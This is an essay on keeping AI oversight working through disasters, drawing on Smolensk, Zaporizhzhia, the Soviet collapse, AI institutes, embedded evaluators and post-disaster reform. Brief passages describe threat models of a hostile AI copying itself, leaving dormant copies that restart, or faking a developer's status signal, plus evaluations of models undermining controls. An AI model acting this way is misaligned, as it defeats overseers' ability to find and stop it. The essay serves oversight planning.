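Distrust puts less pressure on a company to improve when its customers depend on it. A restaurant that gives people food poisoning is likely to lose customers, but an AI provider that most banks rely on may keep its customers after a disaster. Regulators could then learn little from continued use about whether the provider had become safer. Distrust can still influence politics, as when voters demand new rules, but political pressure takes longer to work than losing customers does.

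### When distrust is warranted

Trust is useful when it goes to institutions that deserve it, so more trust is not always better. Japan's nuclear regulators did not deserve the trust they had before Fukushima, and more suspicion might have exposed their failings sooner. Lai and colleagues similarly note that trust in their model may recover because people have forgotten the harm rather than because anyone has repaired it.

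Misplaced distrust can also kill people. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although flying was still much safer per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Patients could similarly die if hospitals stopped using a reliable diagnostic system because an unrelated AI model had crashed a power grid.

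People are not very good at judging which AI failures matter. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the abstract of a paper that tested this in experiments. People assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they conclude too much when an AI fails at a task humans find easy or succeeds at one they find hard. The second mistake may be more dangerous, because an AI system that can prove difficult theorems may still misread a simple instruction while it controls a water supply.

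Whether distrust should spread from one AI system to another depends on what they share. Suppose one company's system has failed disastrously and a hospital uses another company's system. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the cause was a shared component, in which case the hospital's system certainly has the same flaw, and that otherwise there is a 2% chance that it has a similar one. The total chance that the hospital's system is flawed is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31%, which is a good reason to disconnect it if the hospital can manage without it. If investigators then rule out the shared component, the chance falls to 2%, and the hospital can probably reconnect the system.

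The participants in the Arkansas experiment were therefore not necessarily irrational to expect other algorithms to fail. They did not know what the algorithms had in common, and the public would seldom know this in the first days of an AI disaster. Officials could reduce unnecessary distrust by quickly publishing a list of the systems that share the faulty component. But people would have good reason to doubt the list if it came only from the company that caused the disaster.

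## How surviving oversight bodies keep working

A public list of the AI systems that share a faulty component is more useful if someone outside the company has checked it. Checking it after a catastrophe requires an oversight body that still has staff who can test a model, permission to test it and a way to publish the results. No AI oversight body has yet had to work in such conditions, but other institutions have. Poland lost its president and the governor of its central bank on the same morning. Ukraine's nuclear regulator lost access to the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Nuclear weapons and power stations outlasted the Soviet state that supervised them.

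### What an oversight body needs

An oversight body needs legal authority, staff, records, money, communications, access to the technology and public acceptance. Losing just one of these can stop its work. Within six months of the earthquake, Haiti's procurement commission had recovered its server and had new offices, but its members' terms were about to expire.

Continuity planning prepares an organisation to keep working after it loses people, buildings, records or communications. US federal agencies, for example, have long had to plan to restart their essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going for 30 days.

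| Need | Usual protection | Weak point in an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An order of succession, and powers delegated in advance | Most AI institutes have no binding powers to pass on |
| Staff | People in several cities, and agreements to borrow more | Few people can test advanced models |
| Records | Copies in another city, some of them offline | An attacker could alter every connected copy |
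| Money | A reserve, and permission to spend it without a vote | Payment systems may be down |
| Communications | Radios, satellite phones and agreed meeting places | The people at the other end need working equipment too |
| Access to the technology | Copies of models and logs outside the developer's control | The developer usually holds the only copies |
| Public acceptance | Known leaders and a record of publishing honest results | Nobody can build a reputation during the emergency |

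Succession and delegation protect legal authority in different ways. Succession names the people who take over an office when its holder dies or resigns. Delegation lets a subordinate use a particular power while the office stays with its holder, which is more useful when nobody knows whether the head of the agency is alive. A regulator's rules might, for example, let the head of a regional office suspend an AI model for 72 hours if headquarters has not answered for six hours. Without such a rule, that official would have to choose between doing nothing and giving an order that the company could ignore as unauthorized. But a telephone failure could leave a fairly junior official to make a decision that affects millions of people, so the delegated power needs a short time limit.

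An alternative site helps only if it does not depend on the same things as the main one. An agency with offices in two cities has no real backup if staff in both log in through the same cloud provider. Some US agencies can also hand all their essential functions to a different office with its own staff, a protection Haiti's ministries lacked.

### Poland in 2010

On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force plane crashed near Smolensk in western Russia, killing all 96 people on board, including President Lech Kaczyński and the governor of the central bank, Sławomir Skrzypek. According to the broadcaster Belsat, the dead also included 11 top military officials, 14 members of the lower house of parliament and three senators. The heads of two oversight bodies died as well. They were the national ombudsman and the president of the Institute of National Remembrance (IPN, 2021), which investigates Nazi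 and communist crimes.

Others took over the most important duties within hours of the 2010 plane crash that killed Poland's president. The constitution passes the president's duties to the speaker of the lower house, Bronisław Komorowski, and Reuters' *Polish President dies in plane crash* (2010) described him as acting head of state that day. The central bank's first deputy governor, Piotr Wiesiołek, took over from the governor, Skrzypek, and the bank said it was "operating smoothly", according to a report by Barwick. The monetary policy committee was due to meet two days after the crash to discuss procedures, according to HotNews.ro.

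Finding a permanent governor took longer, because only the president can propose a candidate and Poland had just lost its president too. The lower house then appoints the governor, as it did with Skrzypek in January 2007 (Narodowy Bank Polski's *Sławomir Skrzypek*). Komorowski at first signalled that he would wait until after the presidential election, according to Central Banking's *Poland's search to find new governor on hold for now*. He later changed his mind and proposed Marek Belka, a former prime minister, whom the lower house appointed in June, after the deputy had run the bank for two months.

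Succession kept the offices working, but it also changed who made the decisions. Komorowski came from a rival party and was running for president. Within three weeks of the crash, he had lawfully signed an act changing how the Institute of National Remembrance was run, although Kaczyński's party opposed it. The acting head of an AI regulator could also lawfully drop an investigation that the previous head had opened, and the company under investigation would know this.

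The Smolensk crash was a fairly mild test of continuity because it killed leaders but left their staff, offices, records and money untouched. Poland's constitution names only two people who can stand in for the president, the speakers of the two houses of parliament. Luckily, neither was on the plane, though deputy speakers of both houses were. The United States reduces the risk of losing every successor at once by keeping one cabinet member away from the president's annual address to Congress.

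An AI disaster is more likely to cut leaders off from communication than to kill them. Succession rules often don't fully cover a governor who is alive but unreachable, and they may not cover a convincing imitation of the governor's voice giving orders by telephone at all. A continuity plan for AI disasters would therefore need a way to verify who is speaking without relying on the networks under attack. An inexpensive first step would be for officials to agree on code words in person and keep them on paper in a safe.

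### Inspectors without authority at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion. Ukraine's nuclear regulator still has its staff, records and legal authority, but its inspectors cannot enter the plant. Russia has assigned the plant to its own nuclear company, a move Ukraine regards as illegal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has kept a small team of experts there since September 2022.

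All six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant are in cold shutdown, but the fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. On 25 November 2026, the plant lost its only remaining outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th such loss since the invasion. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), four of the plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two of them to save diesel. They also turned off the heating in freezing weather and ran some pumps only when temperatures rose. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last for more than ten days.

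A local ceasefire, the ninth around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, took effect on 5 December (APA's *IAEA* (2026)). World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that repair crews reconnected the line that evening, ending the outage, and that the IAEA was trying to arrange a diesel delivery.

The IAEA's *Update 333* counted the 12th of these failures on 13 December 2025. The plant therefore lost outside power about once every four months until then, and about once every three weeks in the following year. International inspectors were present for nearly all of the failures, so their presence has not protected the power lines.

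The IAEA inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant cannot protect its electrical equipment, because they have no authority over the plant or either army. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, can only call on both sides to stop attacking the equipment. He has said that no reactor should restart while the war threatens safety, according to 112.ua's *The situation at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant is fragile*, but he could not prevent a restart. The inspectors also depend on the occupiers to reach the site. Russian soldiers and police guarded the 37th team, of four experts, when it arrived in November 2026, as Karpenko (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. Russia could end the mission by refusing to let the next team through.

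The IAEA also says its technical mandate prevents it from blaming either side for attacks on the plant. This restraint probably helps it stay there, because it could lose one government's cooperation if it named the attacker. But the restraint means the agency tells the public how much diesel the plant has left without saying who cut the power line.

Oversight bodies can still help by observing. Russia and Ukraine trust the IAEA enough to let it arrange ceasefires so that crews can repair the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's power lines, and they would struggle to negotiate these directly. A similar agreement in October 2025 ended an outage that had already lasted four weeks when repairs began (Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025)). If two governments each suspected the other of causing an AI disaster, AI evaluators might help them negotiate by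 telling both what a model was doing. They would have less time than the IAEA, because an AI system could copy itself to other computers in an afternoon, while shut-down reactors heat up slowly enough to allow a week of negotiation.

### Soviet nuclear weapons and plants after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan and Belarus also had some. None of these three new states had its own system for looking after the warheads.

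After the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear warheads stayed under control mainly because the people who guarded them kept the same jobs. A specialised directorate of the Soviet Defence Ministry had custody of them and carried on under Russian command with its own troops and records. By May 1992, it had brought the battlefield weapons back to Russia. The long-range weapons took longer, partly because Ukraine wanted compensation and security assurances. Russia kept the launch codes in the meantime, and the last warheads left Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

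The Soviet nuclear regulator had its headquarters in Moscow, so when the Soviet Union broke up, the other republics had to set up new regulators while their reactors were running. Ukraine could draw on Soviet inspectors who already worked there. Lithuania had two reactors of the Chernobyl type and very few specialists of its own. It created a regulator in 1991, and nearby Sweden provided experts and paid for safety improvements. Russia's regulator inherited more expertise but had less political support. It argued with the powerful nuclear ministry over who should inspect military sites, and in 1995 President Yeltsin took away its authority over those sites.

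Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium were less secure than the weapons themselves. Soviet sites relied on guards, fences and closed cities, and many kept poor records of their material. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The plant's accounts allowed for small losses during processing, and his thefts were too small to stand out. The police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

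In late 1991, the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that initially let the government spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for safer containers and railway wagons, and for dismantling missiles, bombers and submarines. By 2013, it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 long-range warheads. The United States, the European Union and Japan also funded a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. In 1994, with the Kazakh government's agreement, an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20 bombs, from a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan.

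It is uncertain how much of this success was due to American aid. Existing organisations kept control in the first months, and little of the money arrived in the first two years, when Russian troops did most of the work. Russia also had its own reasons to collect the warheads. The aid probably made more difference later, when it helped to maintain control while guards and scientists were going unpaid and Ukraine could not afford to dismantle its missiles.

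### Why software is harder to control than warheads

AI systems could outlast their overseers too. A developer's servers might keep running after its regulator closed, and a model that thousands of people have downloaded will keep working even if its developer goes bankrupt. Somani and colleagues point out that people can modify open models with little oversight. A government that recovered from a disaster might find many altered versions in use and have no record of who made them.

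Officials can't detect the theft of an AI model by counting copies, the way they can with nuclear warheads. A stolen warhead leaves an empty storage rack, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original where it was. Smirnov took months to steal far too little uranium for a typical bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes just over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief can then make as many more copies as he likes.

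Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system could also leave dormant copies of itself on devices around the world, and that these copies could restart when officials reconnected the networks. Inspectors would have no way of knowing whether they had found every copy.

Computer chips are a better equivalent of uranium. The largest models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. A dormant copy can do little harm without enough computing power to run it. Officials could therefore try to track chips instead of files, but according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Tracking would also become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to run capable models on less hardware.

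The Soviet practice most applicable to AI is paying people to stay at work. If a major developer collapsed, somebody would need to guard its models until a court decided who owned them, and creditors might prefer to sell them quickly. A government could pay the security staff and a few dozen key engineers in the meantime. This would cost far less than the Nunn-Lugar programme, but it would need a legal basis and a budget, which officials could not easily arrange in the week of a disaster.

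### AI security institutes and the EU AI Office

The British and American AI institutes are part of their national governments. If one of these governments stopped working, its institute would lose its budget, secure offices and official standing. The staff might still volunteer, but a developer would have little reason to give its model to a group of former officials.

The institutes' best protection is therefore help from their counterparts abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an international network of institutes that already run joint tests and have agreements with developers. They suggest that the network should host rapid-response teams from allied countries, like those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. If the United States lost its own testers, a British team could examine an American model. The United States would first have to trust Britain with one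 of its most valuable technologies, and that access would be much easier to negotiate before a crisis.

If a developer collapsed, evaluators could lose access to its models the same day, because they often test them on the developer's own computers. They could still examine any model available to download and help a government understand one it had seized. But they could not switch off a system whose controls only the company's engineers understood.

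The European Union's AI Office is less exposed to the failure of any single government because it belongs to the European Commission. If the French government collapsed, the Commission could still use all its powers over general-purpose models, including those made by French developers. But national authorities could not simply take over if the Commission stopped working, because the AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for supervising these models.

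The AI Office can do less about a developer that no longer functions. A fine has little effect on an insolvent company, and an order to withdraw a model from the market does not delete copies already downloaded. The office could warn hospitals and banks to stop using the model if its staff knew enough about the danger to explain it.

### State offices that receive incident reports

California and New York raise their own taxes and run their own courts, so they could keep overseeing AI companies if the federal government failed. California's law requires developers to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. This office has the emergency communications, operations centres and practice that most AI bodies lack, but it has no comparable experience of testing AI models. New York's law gives developers 72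 hours to report an incident and creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator, whose staff already know how to supervise banks during a crisis.

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The code of practice that most large developers have signed gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

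The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", and that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system becomes dangerous. This is a fair criticism of all these laws. A Californian official who received a report could warn utilities and hospitals, but could not use the reporting law to order a developer to shut down a model. The governor could try to order a shutdown under general emergency powers, but the company might challenge the order in court.

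These offices would also struggle to tell if a developer had stopped working, because they depend on the developer to send reports. A company whose staff had fled or whose email had failed would look the same as a company with no incidents. California requires large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Officials would eventually notice a missing summary, but three months is far too long to wait. A daily automatic signal from each developer would let them notice a silence within a day. An attacker or a hostile AI system could fake the signal, so officials would also need to call the developer to check.

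### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

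METR has already had to use this right. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know that METR has seen the evidence, but they cannot check METR's reasoning themselves.

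OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. Unless OpenAI extends the Apollo Research and Transluce pilots, neither team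 will be at OpenAI if a disaster happens in the summer of 2027.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also doubts its independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them.

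Gyges is right that METR could not stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. METR is in much the same position as the IAEA inspectors at Zaporizhzhia, who report what they see for as long as the people in control let them stay. But his criticism applies less to the information METR provides, which nobody outside Anthropic had before. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports embedded evaluation but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

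If the US government stopped working, embedded evaluators could carry on for a while, because their employers are private organisations. They might become the only outsiders able to tell the public what a developer was doing. If the developer stopped working, the evaluators' laptops and internal tools would probably stop working too. The evaluators would still know how the systems were organised and which engineers to call, so they would be valuable advisers to whoever took over. An access agreement could make this easier by letting evaluators tell emergency officials things they are not allowed to publish.

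### Formal crisis mandates

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, want governments to give AI institutes a formal role in crises as well as in research. Governments would have to pay for the extra work and decide which agency is in charge. They would also define the events that trigger emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from companies quickly or to restrict a system temporarily. One reason the paper gives is that the World Health Organization could not take charge of the international response to COVID-19, because it had no means of enforcement and was already weak when the pandemic began.

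At present, if an institute's staff discovered during a disaster that a model was spreading through hospital networks, they could only advise a minister, if they could reach one. If the institute had a mandate to give orders, companies would know in advance whose orders to follow, and the institute would have a reason to practise giving them.

The main objection is that voters do not choose the staff of an AI institute and cannot remove them. Many of these specialists also used to work for the companies they would regulate, or may hope to do so later. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the powers need judicial limits, transparency and democratic scrutiny. However, the institute would have its greatest powers in the worst disasters, when parliament and the courts may be unable to meet and so could not check it.

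Developers might also share less with an institute that could shut their models down. They now give institutes access voluntarily, partly because an institute cannot punish them for what it finds. A law could require them to share, but a reluctant company can comply slowly.

Governments could reduce both problems by having the institute certify that a trigger had occurred and an elected minister decide what to do about it. If no minister could be reached, the institute's director could order a suspension for a few days under a delegated power. A judge would then have to confirm the suspension, and the law could name judges in several cities in case some were unreachable. This would be slower than giving the institute full control, but voters could hold somebody responsible for all but the first few days.

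### Several bodies and a shared cause of failure

Even a strong mandate is of little use if the only body that holds it has stopped working, so a country might want several oversight bodies that can replace one another. If four bodies each have a 30% chance of failing in a major AI disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each body's risk comes from one shared cause, such as the failure of a cloud provider that they all use. The shared cause has a 6% chance of happening and disables all four. Each body also has its own chance of failing when the shared cause does not happen, which has to be about 25.5% to keep its total risk at 30%. The chance that all four fail is then

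0.06 + 0.94 × 0.255⁴ = 0.064,

or about 6%. This is eight times the first figure, although no single body has become less reliable.

Adding a fifth body would reduce the chance that all of them fail from 0.8% to 0.2% if their failures are independent, but only from 6.4% to 6.1% if a shared cause could disable them all. In the shared-cause case, halving each body's separate risk instead would still leave the chance at 6.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would bring it down to 3.4%. Once there are a few bodies, a government should therefore spend its next pound on separating them, for example by moving one to a different cloud provider or giving it its own source of power.

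Existing AI oversight bodies could fail together for several reasons. They all depend on a few developers for access to models, and they recruit from the same small group of specialists. METR, a small nonprofit, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing it would weaken oversight of both companies.

The calculation also assumes that any one of the four bodies could do the whole job alone, and today none of them could. The EU AI Office has legal powers, the British institute has expert testers, METR has access to Anthropic's internal systems, and California's emergency office has experience of disasters. If a response needed all four, losing any one of them would be enough to prevent it. With the same invented numbers, the chance that all four were working would be 24% if their failures were independent, and 29% with the shared cause. A contract that let California call on METR's evaluators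 in an emergency, or an agreement that let British testers work under the EU's legal powers, would allow some of these bodies to fill in for others.

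## When a disaster produces lasting reform

Governments could arrange at any time for oversight bodies to fill in for one another, but they seldom make such arrangements before they need them. Many people in AI policy therefore expect strong rules only after a disaster. Past disasters give this belief mixed support. The Chernobyl accident led to two treaties within five months. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but it led to one weak treaty after five years.

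### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing how the US Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He also defined focusing events as rare, and as events that the public and politicians learn of at about the same time, so officials and companies can't decide how to describe them before the public finds out.

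Birkland found that an event leads to little policy change unless organised groups use it to press for reform. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers asked Congress for specific research and building standards. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief payments.

Another political scientist, John Kingdon, explained in 1984 why a problem can attract attention for years without any change in the law. He thought three things have to coincide: politicians recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called the short period when all three coincide a policy window, and the people who wait for one with a proposal ready policy entrepreneurs. In 2007, before the financial crisis had peaked, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers, for example, and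 Congress created one in 2010.

Invented numbers show how much the speed of drafting can matter. Suppose that support for an AI law is normally 40%, jumps to 80% after a disaster, and then loses half of the remaining gain every four months. Support after t months, in per cent, is

40 + 40 × 0.5^(t/4).

Support stays above 50% for eight months. A law that takes six months to write and pass would still have 54% support, but one that takes a year would have only 45%. If a law needs 60% support to pass, both would fail, because support falls below that level after four months.

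Reform can remain possible for more than a year after a disaster. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 14 years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it took another 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The main US banking reform came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when voters still had the crisis in mind because unemployment was high.

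### Whether disasters improve policy on average

Case studies are a poor guide to how often disasters lead to reform, because researchers tend to write about the disasters that changed something. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether disasters lead to reform using data from 85 countries. The data came from reports in which governments graded their own progress on 22 activities under a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk, from 1 for minor achievement to 5 for comprehensive achievement. To measure change, the researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

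They compared these changes with the disasters of 2007–2011, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970. For each country, they divided the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses by the country's long-term averages. This let them test whether unusually bad years led to unusually large improvements in policy.

About three quarters of the countries reported some progress, but those with worse disasters reported no more than the rest. The correlation between disaster severity and progress was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and types of disaster. Individual countries differed a lot. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its 30-year average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its average, mostly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its score did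 not change.

Japan's score also shows a weakness of the measure. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, but the scale doesn't count this, so it must miss other important reforms too. Governments graded themselves, and nobody outside checked their grades, although Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that countries gained nothing by exaggerating. The database includes any event that killed ten people or affected 100, so many of the events counted were too small to hold a nation's attention. Four years may also be too short for a major law to take effect.

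A second analysis of the same self-reported scores came to a different conclusion. In *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance*, Wanner (2020), whose supervisors included Nohrstedt, sorted the changes between reporting periods into declines, negligible changes and improvements. Countries were more likely to improve after unusually large economic losses. They were also more likely to improve if a disaster affected a large share of the population, especially where citizens could vote governments out and speak freely. But sudden jumps in the death toll made improvement less likely.

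Wanner's main model used only 112 observations from 64 countries, and each reporting period lasted about two years, so he could not tell whether a reform came before or after the disaster. Two careful analyses of similar data disagree, which suggests that any average effect is small or depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* found a similar pattern for city governments, with a few significant effects, all modest.

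These studies are good evidence against the idea that disasters reliably bring reform. They are much weaker evidence about the rare disasters that shock a whole country, and they leave out technological accidents. In Uppsala University's announcement of the results, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt said that researchers need to understand the politics after a disaster. Case studies are more useful for understanding those politics.

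### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning.

The nuclear companies also acted, because they feared that another accident at any plant could end the American industry. In December 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO inspects each plant, grades it and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the managers of a badly run plant have to face their peers.

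Peer pressure worked better when a regulator backed it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. An AI industry body without a strong regulator might have as little effect as INPO did before the shutdown.

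Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty, since the harm stayed inside one country. The IAEA did publish voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on reporting nuclear accidents and helping other countries deal with them, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

The guidelines became useful when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. Fallout crossed much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. On 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties based on the guidelines. One obliges countries to warn others quickly about an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success partly to the IAEA, which gave Cold War rivals a place to negotiate.

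The two treaties were also fairly easy to accept, because neither required countries to build safer reactors. Countries didn't adopt a treaty on nuclear safety itself until 1994, eight years after the accident. That treaty relies on reviews by other members and has no penalties. After an AI disaster, governments might agree within months to warn one another about dangerous systems, but take many years to agree on limits to what developers may build.

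### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

The 2008 financial crisis led to broader reforms than either nuclear accident. In 2009, the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the global financial system. In 2010, regulators agreed on Basel III, an international standard that requires banks to hold more capital against losses, and the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Regulators also began to score the largest banks by their importance to the global financial system. Banks that score high enough automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

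Some of these reforms did not last. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which US banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review primarily blamed the bank's managers, but also found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed. Ten years after the crisis, banks were still lobbying about capital rules, but most voters had stopped paying attention.

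WannaCry, a malicious program that spread in May 2017, was a smaller shock. Within a day it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost the British health service an estimated £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address the program was checking. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

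The British government responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on the lack of any institution with the authority to act. Governments found it harder to justify attacks on hospitals in later negotiations on norms for online behaviour, but those norms are voluntary.

COVID-19 killed far more people than the other cases, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but it led to weak international rules. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. Wilkinson and colleagues say that provisions on sharing vaccines fairly and paying for preparation are missing from it or non-binding. They blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and competition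 for vaccines.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, even obvious precautions became politically difficult. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. The supplement argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. The issue had become so political that a ban may have been harder to pass than before the pandemic.

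### Four conditions from three cases

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once. All major powers suffered similar harm, capable institutions already existed, people agreed on what had gone wrong, and a few officials had enough authority to act quickly. WannaCry met some of these conditions within Britain, and COVID-19 did not. Chatham House studied only these three cases in detail. The table applies the conditions to them and adds Chernobyl as a rough test.

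| Event | Similar harm to major powers | Capable international body | Agreement on the cause | Concentrated authority | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 crisis | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | New standards for banks |
| WannaCry | No | No | Within months | Only within countries | Very little |
| COVID-19 | Mostly | Weak | No | No | A weak treaty after five years |
| Chernobyl | No | Yes | Yes | No | Two treaties in five months |

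Chernobyl and COVID-19 don't fit the theory well. Chernobyl harmed mainly the Soviet Union and its neighbours, and nobody had the authority to impose an agreement, yet the treaties came faster than in any other case. COVID-19 hit every major economy within months, so the harm was very similar across countries, which the theory says should favour reform. The two remaining conditions, a capable institution and agreement on the cause, fit all four cases better.

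Even agreement on a disaster's cause is easier to see in hindsight. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis split along party lines, and its 2011 report was published with two dissenting statements. If COVID-19 had led to a strong treaty, historians might now describe its cause as clear enough.

Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are 16 possible combinations, and three cases cover at most three. A condition could also fit by chance. A meaningless feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in any crisis has a one in four chance of being present in the success and absent in the failure. Researchers who considered 20 such features would expect five to fit. The conditions are therefore best used as a checklist for preparation. Building a capable institution before a crisis is sensible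 even if the other three conditions don't matter.

### Judging a possible warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future risk credible. In 2026, researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) proposed eight tests of whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The event has to be likely and happen early enough for a response to help. People should feel its effects, and it should be sudden enough to create a shared moment. It should also surprise people, or they will not change their minds. They have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development. Finally, a suitable policy has to be ready.

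A cyberattack on infrastructure passes some of these tests easily. Attackers already use AI, so such an attack is likely and could well happen while there is still time to act. It would be visceral if it stopped something people use every day. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. By contrast, a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

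It is less certain that an AI disaster would be sudden or surprising. If attacks become slightly worse each month, people may get used to them. An attack on power or water may also be less of a surprise, because experts have predicted such attacks for decades. The cause would be easier to identify than that of a pandemic, since investigators can sometimes recognise AI agents by their speed, or the company that runs the model can find the attack in its logs.

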